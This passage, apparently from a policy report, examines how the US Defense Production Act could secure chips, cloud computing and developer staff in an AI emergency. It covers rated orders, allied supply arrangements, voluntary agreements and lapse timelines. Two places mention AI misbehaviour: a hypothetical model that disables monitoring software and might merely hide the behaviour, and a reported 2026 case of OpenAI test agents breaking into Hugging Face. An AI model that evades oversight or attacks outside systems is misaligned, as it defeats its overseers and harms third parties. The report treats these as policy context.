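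- **Location.** The rules do not bind Nvidia's foreign subsidiaries. Chips in a subsidiary's warehouse abroad would probably still come, since Nvidia has to fill its order, but the government could not order the subsidiary to release them.
- **Ownership.** Once a cloud company has bought chips for its own data centers, it can often refuse to sell them under the own-use exception.
- **Installation.** The servers need a building with enough power and cooling. Without one, the agency would have 1,250 expensive boxes.

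The server maker is not allowed to accept the order on the condition that Nvidia finds the chips. If it cannot work out a delivery date before the deadline for its answer, it must give its best estimate.

### Chips not yet made

For a very large order, or for a model not yet in production, Nvidia would have to ask its foreign suppliers to prioritize the work. They could refuse or charge more, since foundries commonly sell faster processing at a premium. Commerce lets Nvidia add such costs to the price of a rated order if it incurs them to meet the required date. The US government could therefore pay for faster production in Taiwan, even though it has no power to order it.

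The Defense Production Act protects American suppliers from customers' claims when they prioritize a rated order, but the Commerce Department warns that this protection does not cover a company's foreign subsidiary that chooses to do so. TSMC's plants in Taiwan would not be covered either, so if TSMC delayed another customer's order to help the Pentagon, that customer could sue under its contract.

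Nvidia could refuse to restart production of an older chip model that it no longer supplied, even if the government's software ran only on that model.

The table compares estimated waits for 10,000 chips in working servers. The first row assumes the agency already has a data center ready.

| Route | Estimated wait | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips in the United States or arriving soon | 1–2 months | None beyond the US companies that the rating binds |
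| New chips, if foreign suppliers put them first | 6–9 months | TSMC and the memory makers |
| New chips, in the normal queue | 6–9 months plus the wait for a slot, possibly well over a year | None |
| New US factories | Several years | Builders, equipment makers and Congress |

All of these are slower than taking over chips in a running data center, which a cloud provider could probably do within hours. Buying makes more sense for a crisis that will last many months.

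### What allied governments have promised

The Department of War listed security-of-supply arrangements with 18 countries as of March 2026, up from eight in 2021. These arrangements let the department and its contractors ask companies in a partner country for priority delivery, and let the partner ask the same of American companies. Canada has a similar agreement with the Commerce Department.

The list includes South Korea, which makes most HBM, and the Netherlands, home of the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan and Singapore are also on it. Taiwan, the most important country in the supply chain, has no arrangement.

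Even where an arrangement exists, it is not binding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) warns that such arrangements could fail in an emergency. A foreign company could receive priority in the United States for years and then decline an American request. The report suggests that Congress might discourage this by suspending a partner country's arrangement after a refusal.

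Some partner governments have drawn up codes of conduct, under which companies voluntarily agree to make "every reasonable effort" to give priority support. The department lists codes for seven European countries but none for South Korea or Japan. To get HBM sooner from Samsung, the Pentagon would ask South Korea's defense ministry, which would ask Samsung. According to Defense and Munitions' *DOD, Republic of Korea Ministry of National Defense enter Security of Supply*, the arrangement commits the two governments only to an "intent" to support each other's requests.

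The arrangements also cover only Pentagon contracts. Homeland Security could not use them for the 1,250 servers unless the Pentagon bought the servers on its behalf. The arrangements are reciprocal, so in a worldwide shortage South Korea could ask for priority on Nvidia chips for its own military, and Commerce would have to decide whether that served US national defense.

Taiwan might well help without a written arrangement, since American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defense. But putting one order first would delay others, and much of the delay would fall on those American customers. A conflict over Taiwan would be worse, because the plants might not be able to ship at all. FEMA could get respirators from 3M's Chinese plants only because China allowed the exports, and an AI chip order would depend on Taiwan and South Korea in the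 same way.

### Where a rating only moves the shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging were the tightest stages of the AI chip supply chain in 2025 and 2026. Giving one buyer priority at these stages, whether through a US rating or a supplier's voluntary choice, would only take supplies from other buyers, as with the vaccine makers' filters.

Government orders for HBM spread the shortage beyond AI. Micron estimates that making HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. A memory maker that shifts wafers to HBM for a government order therefore has much less ordinary memory to sell to makers of phones, cars and laptops.

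A priority rating also cannot add capacity from an unrelated production line. Commerce gives the example of a factory with two lines that make different products on different equipment, where a rated order for one line's product does not affect the other line. Similarly, a rating for AI chips could displace other chips that need the same packaging, but it could not turn a plant for simple car chips into one for AI processors.

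Fuel refiners had a similar problem in October 2026, when Trump invoked the Act to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, said production could not grow because there was "no slack in U.S. refining", according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. He thought the money might speed up some expansions but bring no short-term benefit.

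Baker thought Title III could reduce dependence on foreign chip plants by paying for American foundries and even an American maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. The sums so far have been small compared with the cost of a single advanced chip plant, which is more than $10 billion. In 2023, the Pentagon gave three companies about $96 million in Title III money for circuit boards and related parts, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Eric Chewning, a former defense official quoted by Hudson, asked whether the Act was "really expanding capacity" or just rearranging what already existed.

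Baker also suggested that the government might use Title I before any crisis to reserve some capacity for general-purpose chips, because companies increasingly design chips for their own products. That would help an agency whose software cannot run on a cloud company's in-house design, but the reserved capacity would have to be in the United States.

### The proposal for a DX rating

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every cognitive task. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). As part of the program, Congress would direct the Secretary of Defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority that the rules allow.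 All 12 commissioners voted to submit the report.

Congress does not appear to have acted on the proposal. It also fit the rules poorly, because ratings apply to orders for approved programs, not to classes of goods. A narrower version did not require action by Congress, since the Secretary of Defense and his deputy already approve every DX rating.

Supporters of the program argued that the United States could not risk coming second. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as quoted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. Critics replied that the Commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and that an American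 crash program could start such a race.

A DX rating has worked for a single program. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved one for the MRAP, an armored vehicle designed to survive roadside bombs in Iraq, so that its builders would get steel and other parts first. The AI proposal was much broader. If every AI company's servers, memory, cooling systems and transformers had a DX rating, suppliers would again have to sort those orders by delivery date. The Pentagon's DO orders for weapons that need the same parts would have to wait behind them.

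Some suppliers would put rated orders in the wrong sequence. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), by the American foundry SkyWater Technology, applies "first in, first out" to orders with the same rating, but Commerce's rule puts the earliest required delivery date first. Suppose a foundry has two orders with the same rating, one received on March 1 and due on June 30, the other received on March 8 and due on April 15. If it followed SkyWater's summary, it would start with the order due in June and might miss the April deadline.

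The strongest objection is that DX would add little where AI chips are scarce. The large orders ahead of the government's at Nvidia come from cloud providers and AI developers. Most are unrated, so a DO rating would already move the government past them. Neither rating has force in Taiwan or South Korea. DX would help mainly at American suppliers with many defense customers, such as makers of circuit boards or power equipment.

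Grabow's complaint that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries also applies. A DX rating costs the Treasury nothing, but a company that gets its parts first benefits at the expense of other buyers.

### The chip shortage of 2021

The government did not use priority ratings to end the severe chip shortage of 2021. Carmakers had canceled chip orders early in the pandemic, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of phones and computers. When demand for cars recovered, carmakers could not get enough chips and had to idle plants in 2021.

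The Biden administration was using ratings for vaccines at the time, but it relied on persuasion for chips. Officials pressed Taiwan and TSMC to help carmakers, and TSMC said it would make 60 percent more of one important type of car chip than in 2020. In September, the Commerce Department asked chip makers and their customers for data on inventories and orders. Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had ways to require answers if companies did not volunteer them. She meant the Act's power to gather information, not an order to rearrange production.

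More than 150 companies responded to Commerce's request. Commerce published the results in January 2022, four months after the request. The typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, so taking chips out of American inventories would have achieved little. Commerce concluded that the main bottleneck was wafer capacity, which would take years to expand. Later in 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing.

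This and the very small number of rated orders that GAO counted from Commerce suggest that the department is reluctant to use ratings for a shortage of commercial goods. But the 2021 shortage is a weak guide to an AI emergency. Defending the power grid from an AI-enabled attack is much easier to describe as national defense than keeping car plants open. Most of the missing car chips also came from foreign foundries that a rating could not reach. In an AI emergency, the government could begin with chips that Nvidia was about to deliver, and it might need only a few thousand of them.

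## Redirecting developer staff

Chips are of little use without people who know how to run them. In an AI emergency, the government might most need the few dozen engineers and researchers who built a particular model. Title I lets the government order their employer to deliver a service, but not order the staff to work. Every lawful way to enlist them requires their consent, and most of the formal ways would take months to set up for AI.

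### Ordering a service, not a worker

Suppose that on March 1, Homeland Security places a rated order requiring an AI developer to investigate why its newest model keeps disabling monitoring software and to deliver a written report by March 31. The order binds the company, which chooses and pays the engineers. If an engineer refuses the work, the company can reassign or dismiss her, but she has broken no law. Her only contract is her employment contract, which the priority power does not cover.

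The allocation clause has no exception for employment contracts, so the government might argue that it can allocate engineers as "services". A directive could probably make a developer move a team from its next product to emergency work, since companies reassign staff all the time, but the engineers could still quit.

Extending the clause into a power over individuals would run into the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude. It would also go further than the World War II laws on which Congress modeled the Act, since Congress never passed the national service law that President Roosevelt requested in January 1944.

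Freelancers are a less clear case. The Act's definition of a "person" who must accept rated orders includes individuals, as Neenan and Nicastro note, and a self-employed security researcher has customers rather than an employer. Read literally, the Act would let the government send her a rated order for an audit. The order would be hard to enforce because courts generally refuse to order anyone to perform personal services.

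### What would count as performance

A supplier can refuse an order for a service it does not perform, so the developer might object that it sells access to models, not research. That objection would be weaker if the developer also sold custom engineering to business customers.

A rated order also needs a specific delivery date, and nobody can promise a discovery by March 31. Federal research contracts handle this uncertainty in two main ways: some require a defined end product, and others require a set amount of work over a set period. The government could write the order in the example in several ways:

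| What the order requires by March 31 | How officials could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 800 engineer-days of work on the problem | Time records and staff lists | The company can assign its least useful engineers |
| 500 specified tests, with full records | Rerun a sample of the tests | The tests may miss the cause |
| A repaired model that no longer disables monitoring | Test the new model | Nobody may know how to repair it, or the model may only hide the behavior |

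Suppose the government orders a company to provide 800 engineer-days, or 40 engineers for 20 days. Eight of the 40 understand how the company trained the model, and six of those eight resign over the order. The company replaces the six with engineers from another team and still delivers 800 engineer-days. This satisfies the order, even though the government has lost most of the people it wanted.

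A contract can name key staff and require the government's approval to replace them. If those staff leave, officials have a reason to complain, but the contract does not bring the staff back.

If the resignations make the report late, the company must explain the delay and give a new date, but it commits no crime, because losing staff is not a willful violation. Managers who privately told their engineers to work slowly would be breaking the law, but prosecutors would struggle to prove it, because outsiders can't easily tell deliberate delay from difficult research.

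Rated orders therefore suit narrow work that someone else can repeat, such as the 500 tests. Officials would still need their own experts to choose the tests and rerun some of them.

### How AI staff might respond

AI engineers can refuse reassignment more easily than most workers because they can more easily find another job. California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, and rivals are keen to hire.

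Staff at AI developers have put pressure on their employers before by resigning or threatening to resign. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. The board reinstated him within days.

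The 2026 dispute over Claude produced a milder reaction. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's two prohibitions. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over her company's own agreement with the Pentagon. No mass resignation followed, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. Most staff would therefore probably stay after an unpopular order, but an order that depended on eight people could fail if a few of them left.

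The order's purpose probably matters more than its legal form. The letters and resignations were about weapons and surveillance, but engineers might well volunteer to find flaws in hospital software or examine a dangerous model. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same kind of research.

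There is less evidence on how staff would respond to an order to slow development. Some safety researchers have left with public warnings, including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026, but people who resign publicly are not representative of those who stay. Many employees hold shares in their company and would lose money in a long halt. An order to stop a training run would need little cooperation, since a few operators can stop one, but the idled researchers could then move to a company that was still developing AI, perhaps abroad.

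### The Executive Reserve and ordinary hiring

The Act has its own scheme for bringing industry experts into government, the National Defense Executive Reserve. President Eisenhower created it in 1956, modeling it on the business executives who had run war production in the two world wars. Any agency may set up and train a unit of volunteers, but they can take up government posts only after the Secretary of Homeland Security declares in writing that an emergency affecting national defense exists and that the agency needs the unit.

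In 2008, GAO reported that no event had triggered the Reserve's use. Neenan and Nicastro found no active unit in October 2023, even though the pandemic might have seemed a good reason to activate one. An agency that wanted AI specialists in an emergency would have to recruit and train them beforehand. The Reserve was also originally designed for executives, who know how to run an industry but may not know how to examine an AI model.

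A bill in Congress would open the Reserve to "private persons with unique expertise", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill does not define "unique expertise". Members could work on skills shortages and report to a new subcommittee on emerging technology, whose fields would include AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

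The same bill would let agencies use funding under the Act to recruit and retain workers in "defense-critical occupations". If the government counted AI engineering among these occupations, it could pay engineers to stay through an emergency, which would address resignations more directly than a rating does.

The government can already bring in outside experts through ordinary hiring. The Act lets the President employ people "of outstanding experience and ability", and other laws let agencies appoint outside experts for up to 130 days a year. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including one each from OpenAI and Meta, as part-time reserve officers. This small program is the closest working equivalent to the Executive Reserve.

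| Route | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rated order for a service | The company's work, by staff it chooses | In routine use, though not known for AI safety research |
| Voluntary agreement | Cooperation between competitors, possibly including loans of staff | In use for shipping and approved for nuclear fuel; none announced for AI |
| National Defense Executive Reserve | Trained volunteers from industry | No active unit in October 2023 |
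| Hiring and temporary appointments | Experts who work for the government | In use |

People who move between a developer and the government bring conflicts of interest. An engineer on leave from one company could see a competitor's unreleased model and then return to her old job. Conflict-of-interest rules could bar her from work involving the competitor, but then she could not help with an emergency there. Security clearance is another obstacle, especially because many AI researchers are not US citizens.

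### How long the COVID-19 agreement took

A voluntary agreement could let companies lend one another staff without anyone joining the government. The 2020 agreement on medical supplies shows how long such an arrangement can take. FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2020), published in the Federal Register, gives most of the dates.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
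| March 27, 2020 | Trump delegates the power to set up agreements for the pandemic | – |
| May 12 | FEMA announces a public meeting and asks for comments | 46 |
| May 21 | Public meeting | 9 |
| June 5 | Comments close, with 34 received | 15 |
| August 17 | FEMA publishes the agreement | 73 |
| October 13 | First meeting to put it into practice | 57 |
| December 7 | First plan of action, for protective equipment | 55 |
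| May 24, 2021 | Four more plans, for tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases | 168 |
| October 15, 2021 | Sixth plan, for transporting health supplies | 144 |

The agreement came 97 days after the public notice, and the first plan of action, which sets out what companies may do together, came 112 days after that. Companies signed on different days. MedTech Dive reported that FEMA would invite organizations to join, and the agreement applied to each one once it had signed.

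The wait for the first plan was far longer than the 12 days between the 3M memorandum and FEMA's announcement of its rated orders. By December 7, 3M had filled FEMA's orders, and the FDA authorized the first vaccine four days later.

Public consultation took only 24 of the 97 days. Drafting and official approvals took most of the rest. FEMA needed the Attorney General's permission to start consulting companies, and he later had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. He then had to make a similar finding for every plan of action. Officials could probably move faster in an emergency if they prepared the documents in advance.

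The agreement produced six plans and a set of subcommittees. The oxygen subcommittee, for example, met to set priorities with Justice Department staff present, according to the Federal Register (2021). FEMA, not the companies, had the authority to decide who received scarce goods, and only when a shortage threatened immediate and substantial harm.

It is hard to find goods that moved because of the agreement. In December 2021, GAO credited it with a plan that helps coordinate the distribution of protective equipment, and credited priority ratings with speeding the delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators. The comparison is a little unfair, since the agreement was also meant for later pandemics and ran until August 2025. But in October 2023, Neenan and Nicastro listed two shipping agreements as the federal government's only such agreements, although FEMA's still had almost two years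 left.

Section 708 is still in use. The Justice Department has approved an agreement, run by the Energy Department, that lets companies cooperate across the nuclear fuel supply chain, from mining to reprocessing.

### An agreement for AI developers

An agreement for AI developers could let them lend safety researchers, share findings about dangerous behavior or pool computing time. It would have to go through these steps:

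1. The government finds that there may be a direct threat to national defense or to preparations for it, as the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires.
2. An agency sponsors the agreement. Any department with powers under Executive Order 13603 could do so, including Commerce and Homeland Security.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), approves talks with the companies.
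4. The sponsor consults publicly, drafts the agreement and certifies that national defense needs it.
5. The Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would work.
6. The companies sign, and the sponsor and the Attorney General repeat their findings for each plan of action.

At FEMA's pace, an AI agreement announced on March 1 would have its first plan in late September. The government could avoid most of that delay by finishing the agreement before an emergency, much as FEMA's agreement covered any pandemic during its five-year term. The Act's antitrust defense is also permanent, while most of the Act needs regular renewal and lapsed for some weeks in October and November 2025.

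Developers have reason to want the antitrust protection. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Developers would ordinarily seek reassurance through Justice Department and FTC reviews, but according to Just Security these often take months, which is too long when the need is urgent.

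Sharing findings carries the least antitrust risk. Six large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which they cooperate to some extent. A developer might still withhold findings, because explaining how its model evades monitoring could reveal how it trained the model. FEMA's rules on sensitive information cover methods, programs and code, so they could serve as a starting point, but they cannot make a rival's engineers forget a training method they have seen.

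Lending staff makes the secrecy problem worse, because the borrowed researchers return to their own employer knowing more about the borrower's work. The lender would also want the borrower to promise not to hire them. The Justice Department has prosecuted competitors for agreements not to hire each other's workers, so the plan would have to authorize that promise explicitly. The researchers would have to agree to the loan too.

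Computing time is easier to lend and return than staff. Neenan and Nicastro note that section 708 offers a defense against some breach-of-contract claims as well as antitrust claims, which could help a company that delayed service to its customers to free chips for a rival. However, an agreement on how much computing each developer may use could look like a deal to limit output.

A joint pause in development raises that problem directly. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because Section 1 requires an agreement, but Lawfare points out that the risk grows with the level of commitment.

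Section 708 could supply the missing antitrust defense, but its heading in the U.S. Code refers to preparedness programs and the "expansion of production capacity and supply". A pause is easier to justify as preparedness than as expansion, though a court might reject even that argument. The defense would not bind competition authorities in Europe.

Another objection is political, because the sponsoring agency chooses whom to invite, and an agreement could strengthen the largest developers and shut out smaller ones. Having Justice Department and FTC staff at meetings reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic might also be wary of a committee chaired by a government that had just tried to cut it off from federal work. Participants in FEMA's agreement could withdraw, and a developer that distrusted the sponsor could do the same in the middle of an emergency.

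The most workable agreement would be narrow. Companies would share findings about specific dangers and lend named volunteers for a fixed period, and the agreement would leave any pause to separate legislation. Companies could sign it now and rehearse it once a year.

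## How fast an order could come in an AI emergency

A federal agency that already had a rated contract with a cloud provider could probably get computing time within a day or two of deciding it was needed. An agency without such a contract would wait about two weeks, judging by the pandemic orders. In October 2025, that agency could not have placed a new rated order at all, because most of the Act had lapsed. An incident in July 2026 provides dates for testing these estimates.

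### The Hugging Face incident

A group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
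| July 21 | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts the large training run again |

Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) gives the dates of the two July announcements. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on August 26 with the company's technical report and a separate investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The pause dates come from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* and from Axios.

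Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, and the public learned whose agents were responsible five days later. Unless the companies had warned officials privately, the government could not have acted against OpenAI before July 21.

### A Title I order on the same calendar

Suppose that Homeland Security had decided on Tuesday, July 21, to rent 10,000 AI chips to search critical software for flaws that other AI agents might exploit. It would have had to:

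1. fit the purchase into an approved national defense program. The existing program for emergency preparedness probably covers a cyberattack, so no cabinet secretary would have had to sign a new determination.
2. find a provider and agree on the work, the price and the security rules.
3. issue the rated order.
4. wait for the provider's answer, which can take as little as six hours if the hazard has already struck.
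5. take over the chips, which a provider could probably free within hours.

Only the second step would normally take long. The table shows estimates of how soon each kind of order would have been ready, based on the pace of comparable 2020 orders where they exist.

| Route, starting on July 21 | Ready by | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated order under a contract the agency already has | July 22 | Six hours for the answer, then some hours to free the chips |
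| Allocation order | July 25 | Four days for FEMA's export rule |
| New rated contract | August 2 | 12 days each for GM and 3M |
| New rated contract without the emergency sentence | August 21 | The same 12 days, plus 15 working days for the answer |
| New servers, using chips already in the country | Late August to late September | One to two months |
| Voluntary agreement with its first plan of action | February 15, 2027 | FEMA's pace in 2020 |

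The first three routes would have been ready at least two weeks before OpenAI announced its pauses on August 18. Leaving out the sentence about emergency preparedness would have caused a delay of up to 19 days, longer than the contract negotiations.

The 12-day estimate could be too short, because GM's head start makes the government look faster than it was. But an order for cloud computing could also come sooner, since providers sell a standard service at published prices. Pfizer got its priority rating eight days after its chief executive publicly asked for help.

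The estimate for an allocation order is probably too low. When FEMA wrote its export rule, Trump had already made the scarcity finding for medical supplies, and nobody has made one for AI chips or computing time. Commerce would also have to write its allocation plan.

Voluntary agreements have not become much faster. FEMA officials told GAO that minimum waiting periods had partly caused the delay in 2020, and the agency asked Congress in November 2024 to relax them. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said he had been working on an agreement for the defense industry since about September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

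### What an order could have been for

No order could have stopped the attack, which was over before the government had any public sign of it. An order issued afterward could have served four purposes.

**Computing time for defense.** The 10,000 chips could have been searching hospital or power-company software by July 22. Title I suits this use, but it would have helped only if Homeland Security could not rent the chips in the ordinary way. In 2020, hospitals and governments were bidding for the same respirators, whereas officials responding to the Hugging Face attack were probably shorter of information than of chips.

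Many cybersecurity firms sell emergency investigations as a regular service, so they would normally have to accept a rated order for one. Homeland Security could have put its request ahead of a firm's other clients, including any dealing with break-ins of their own.

OpenAI published its full account 37 days after it concluded that its agents were responsible. The government could have used a rated order to demand a report by July 31, but OpenAI could have answered that it doesn't sell investigations of its own models. The Act's power to gather information, which Biden used for his 2023 reporting rule, fits this purpose better because it does not depend on what a company sells.

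A directive to halt training issued on July 25 would have come 24 days before OpenAI announced its pauses. Among the possible orders, this one could have made the most difference in timing, but it also has the weakest legal case because of the doubts about using the Act to idle a data center. Officials would also have had to explain why the steps OpenAI took on July 20 to contain the agents were not enough.

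If a company refused to contain its agents, a directive that took four days to write could matter a great deal, although an agent that keeps spreading can do most of its damage in that time.

### How ready the agencies are

An order would involve at least three parts of the government. The Commerce Department administers the rules that cover computing. The Department of Homeland Security can approve programs for priority ratings and place the orders. FEMA, which is part of Homeland Security, coordinates use of the Act across the government.

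Homeland Security has the most practice placing ratings of any civilian department. According to GAO, nearly half of the ratings it placed in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 were for natural disaster recovery supplies. Commerce knows the rules best but rarely places ratings itself. GAO's testimony does not mention computing services, so it provides no evidence that either department has rehearsed an order for them.

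The general rules for priorities and allocations are in place. GAO found in 2008 that some departments had no such regulations, but each has since written its own. The standard elements of a rated order also provide a template for the rating. An agency would still have to describe the computing work it wanted, including the type of chip, the security rules and the customers' services that the provider should not interrupt. That description is worth drafting in advance.

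GAO also recommended in 2008 that five departments, including Homeland Security, consider approving programs and rating contracts before any emergency for the items they would probably need in one. In December 2021, GAO reported that the departments said they had procedures for this in place or under review. For computing, this would mean signing a standing contract with one or more cloud providers and rating it. The Pentagon already has something similar. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion in cloud orders. Those orders probably carry a rating, since the department rates all its procurement contracts. In an AI emergency, the fastest way to place an order could therefore be through the Pentagon, even if another department needed the chips.

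Agencies have corrected several of the problems they had in 2020:

- HHS, which had little experience with the Act before the pandemic, set up offices to review requests for ratings and to manage the expansion of production. At the end of 2021 it still had no plan for using the Act in future shortages, but it had taken several steps toward one by March 2023.
- The Pentagon opened a permanent office in October 2020 to help other agencies with purchases, and it wrote down procedures for moving money between departments quickly.
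- The Office of Management and Budget began collecting data on ratings in July 2021, after agencies had trouble tracking their own. As GAO describes it, the collection covers only ratings related to COVID-19.
- The Pentagon and HHS now teach their contracting officers and suppliers how to pass a rating down the supply chain.

The Pentagon's office is the most useful of these for an AI emergency, because Homeland Security or Commerce could borrow its contracting staff. HHS's new offices would not help much because the department's powers cover health resources.

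GAO does not report how many people the Pentagon and HHS have trained. Probably only a small number could write a rated order for computing time, because that takes knowledge of both the Act and cloud contracts.

Funding and staffing problems could also delay an order. A rated order is a purchase, so an agency needs funds for it. Parts of Homeland Security went without funding from February 14 to April 30, 2026, the longest shutdown on record for a federal department, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). During a shutdown, agencies can generally sign new contracts only to protect life or property. A serious AI attack would probably qualify, but lawyers would have to agree first. In early December 2026, the nominee to run Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for a Senate vote.

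### When the Act itself expires

Congress has to renew most of the Act regularly, and it has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). After September 2025 it renewed the Act for months at a time instead of years.

| Period | Status of Title I | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force | 2018 renewal |
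| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | None |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force | Stopgap spending law |
| January 30 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Annual defense policy law |
| September 30 to December 11, 2026 | In force | Second stopgap spending law |

Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 5371* (2025) confirms that the first stopgap became law on November 12. Trump signed the second, H.R. 6500, on September 2, 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for transportation and veterans' programs but not the Defense Production Act, which the law also extends. Section 2004, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026.

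If the Hugging Face incident had happened nine months earlier and OpenAI had reached its conclusion on October 20, 2025, the lapse would have prevented agencies from signing a new rated contract until November 12. That 23-day wait is almost twice as long as the 12 days GM's contract took.

A lapse does not cancel everything. The law firm Haynes Boone's lawyers, Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025), in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, set out what happens:

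- Companies must keep filling rated contracts that they signed before the lapse.
- Section 707, which protects suppliers from claims by displaced customers, does not expire.
- Agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones.
- Agencies can arguably place new rated orders under a rated contract that lets them order as needs arise, because doing so carries out an existing contract.

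This is another reason to sign a standing contract for computing time before an emergency. The contract would save about 11 days in normal times and might be the only way to place an order during a lapse. However, an order placed during a lapse might not be valid, and a provider that did not want to displace a large customer could challenge it in court.

A directive would be less likely than a contract to outlast the Act. The clause that preserves existing obligations covers those "entered into" under the Act, and a company does not enter into a directive the government imposes on it. An allocation order would therefore probably end when the Act lapsed, even if its own end date were later.

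The armed forces can still place priority orders during a lapse in the Defense Production Act, because Commerce's rules also rest on older laws, such as section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, that allow such orders for military needs. Homeland Security could not rely on those laws for a civilian emergency. The Act previously lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole Gulf War.

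By December 3, 2026, Congress had passed neither a new stopgap nor the annual defense policy bill, so the Act was still due to expire on December 11. Lawmakers were discussing a stopgap that would run until February or March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap would renew the Act only if Congress included a section like the one in September's law. The defense policy bill could also carry an extension, as it did in December 2025. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would work on both bills before the end of the session.

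If neither passed in time, the government would lose its funding and its power to issue new ratings on the same day. The Rio Times reported that bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of a shutdown by December 12 at 17.5 percent. The Act could also lapse without a shutdown if Congress passed a stopgap that left it out.

While the September stopgap is in force, agencies cannot start any project or activity that had no funding in fiscal year 2026. Homeland Security could probably buy the 10,000 chips with money for its existing cyber-defense work, but it could not use the stopgap money to create a new program for testing dangerous AI models.

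### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, which would reopen the Executive Reserve to outside experts, would also renew the expiring parts of the Act until September 30, 2031. Preventing a lapse for five years might be the bill's most useful effect for an AI emergency.

The bill would also let the President use Title I only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency that the Secretary of HHS has determined to exist.

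How many orders this requirement would affect depends on how one reads the bill. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition for using Title I at all. But the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the three triggers in section 101(b), which covers only control of the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. Under that text, the government would need a declaration to ration AI chips across the economy but not to place one rated order for 10,000 of them.

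The narrower reading is more convincing. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of ratings a year for ordinary military purchases, and a committee is unlikely to have voted 41–0 to make each of them depend on a declared emergency. Still, some lawmakers may have understood the bill as the Congressional Research Service does, and a company fighting an order would argue for the wider reading.

If the condition did apply, an AI incident would fit some of the triggers better than others:

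- **National emergency.** The law on national emergencies does not define the term, so the President could declare one over an AI incident. He would have to name the powers he meant to use, publish the declaration and notify Congress.
- **Natural disaster.** An attack by AI agents is not a natural disaster.
- **Public health emergency.** An AI incident would qualify if it led to a disease outbreak, for example because someone had used a model to make a pathogen. A break-in at a company like Hugging Face would not.

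The President might not need a new declaration for every attack. In 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and his successors have renewed it. The government could cite that declaration if a foreign group used AI agents to attack American hospitals. The declaration would not cover agents that an American company ran in the United States, as in the Hugging Face case.

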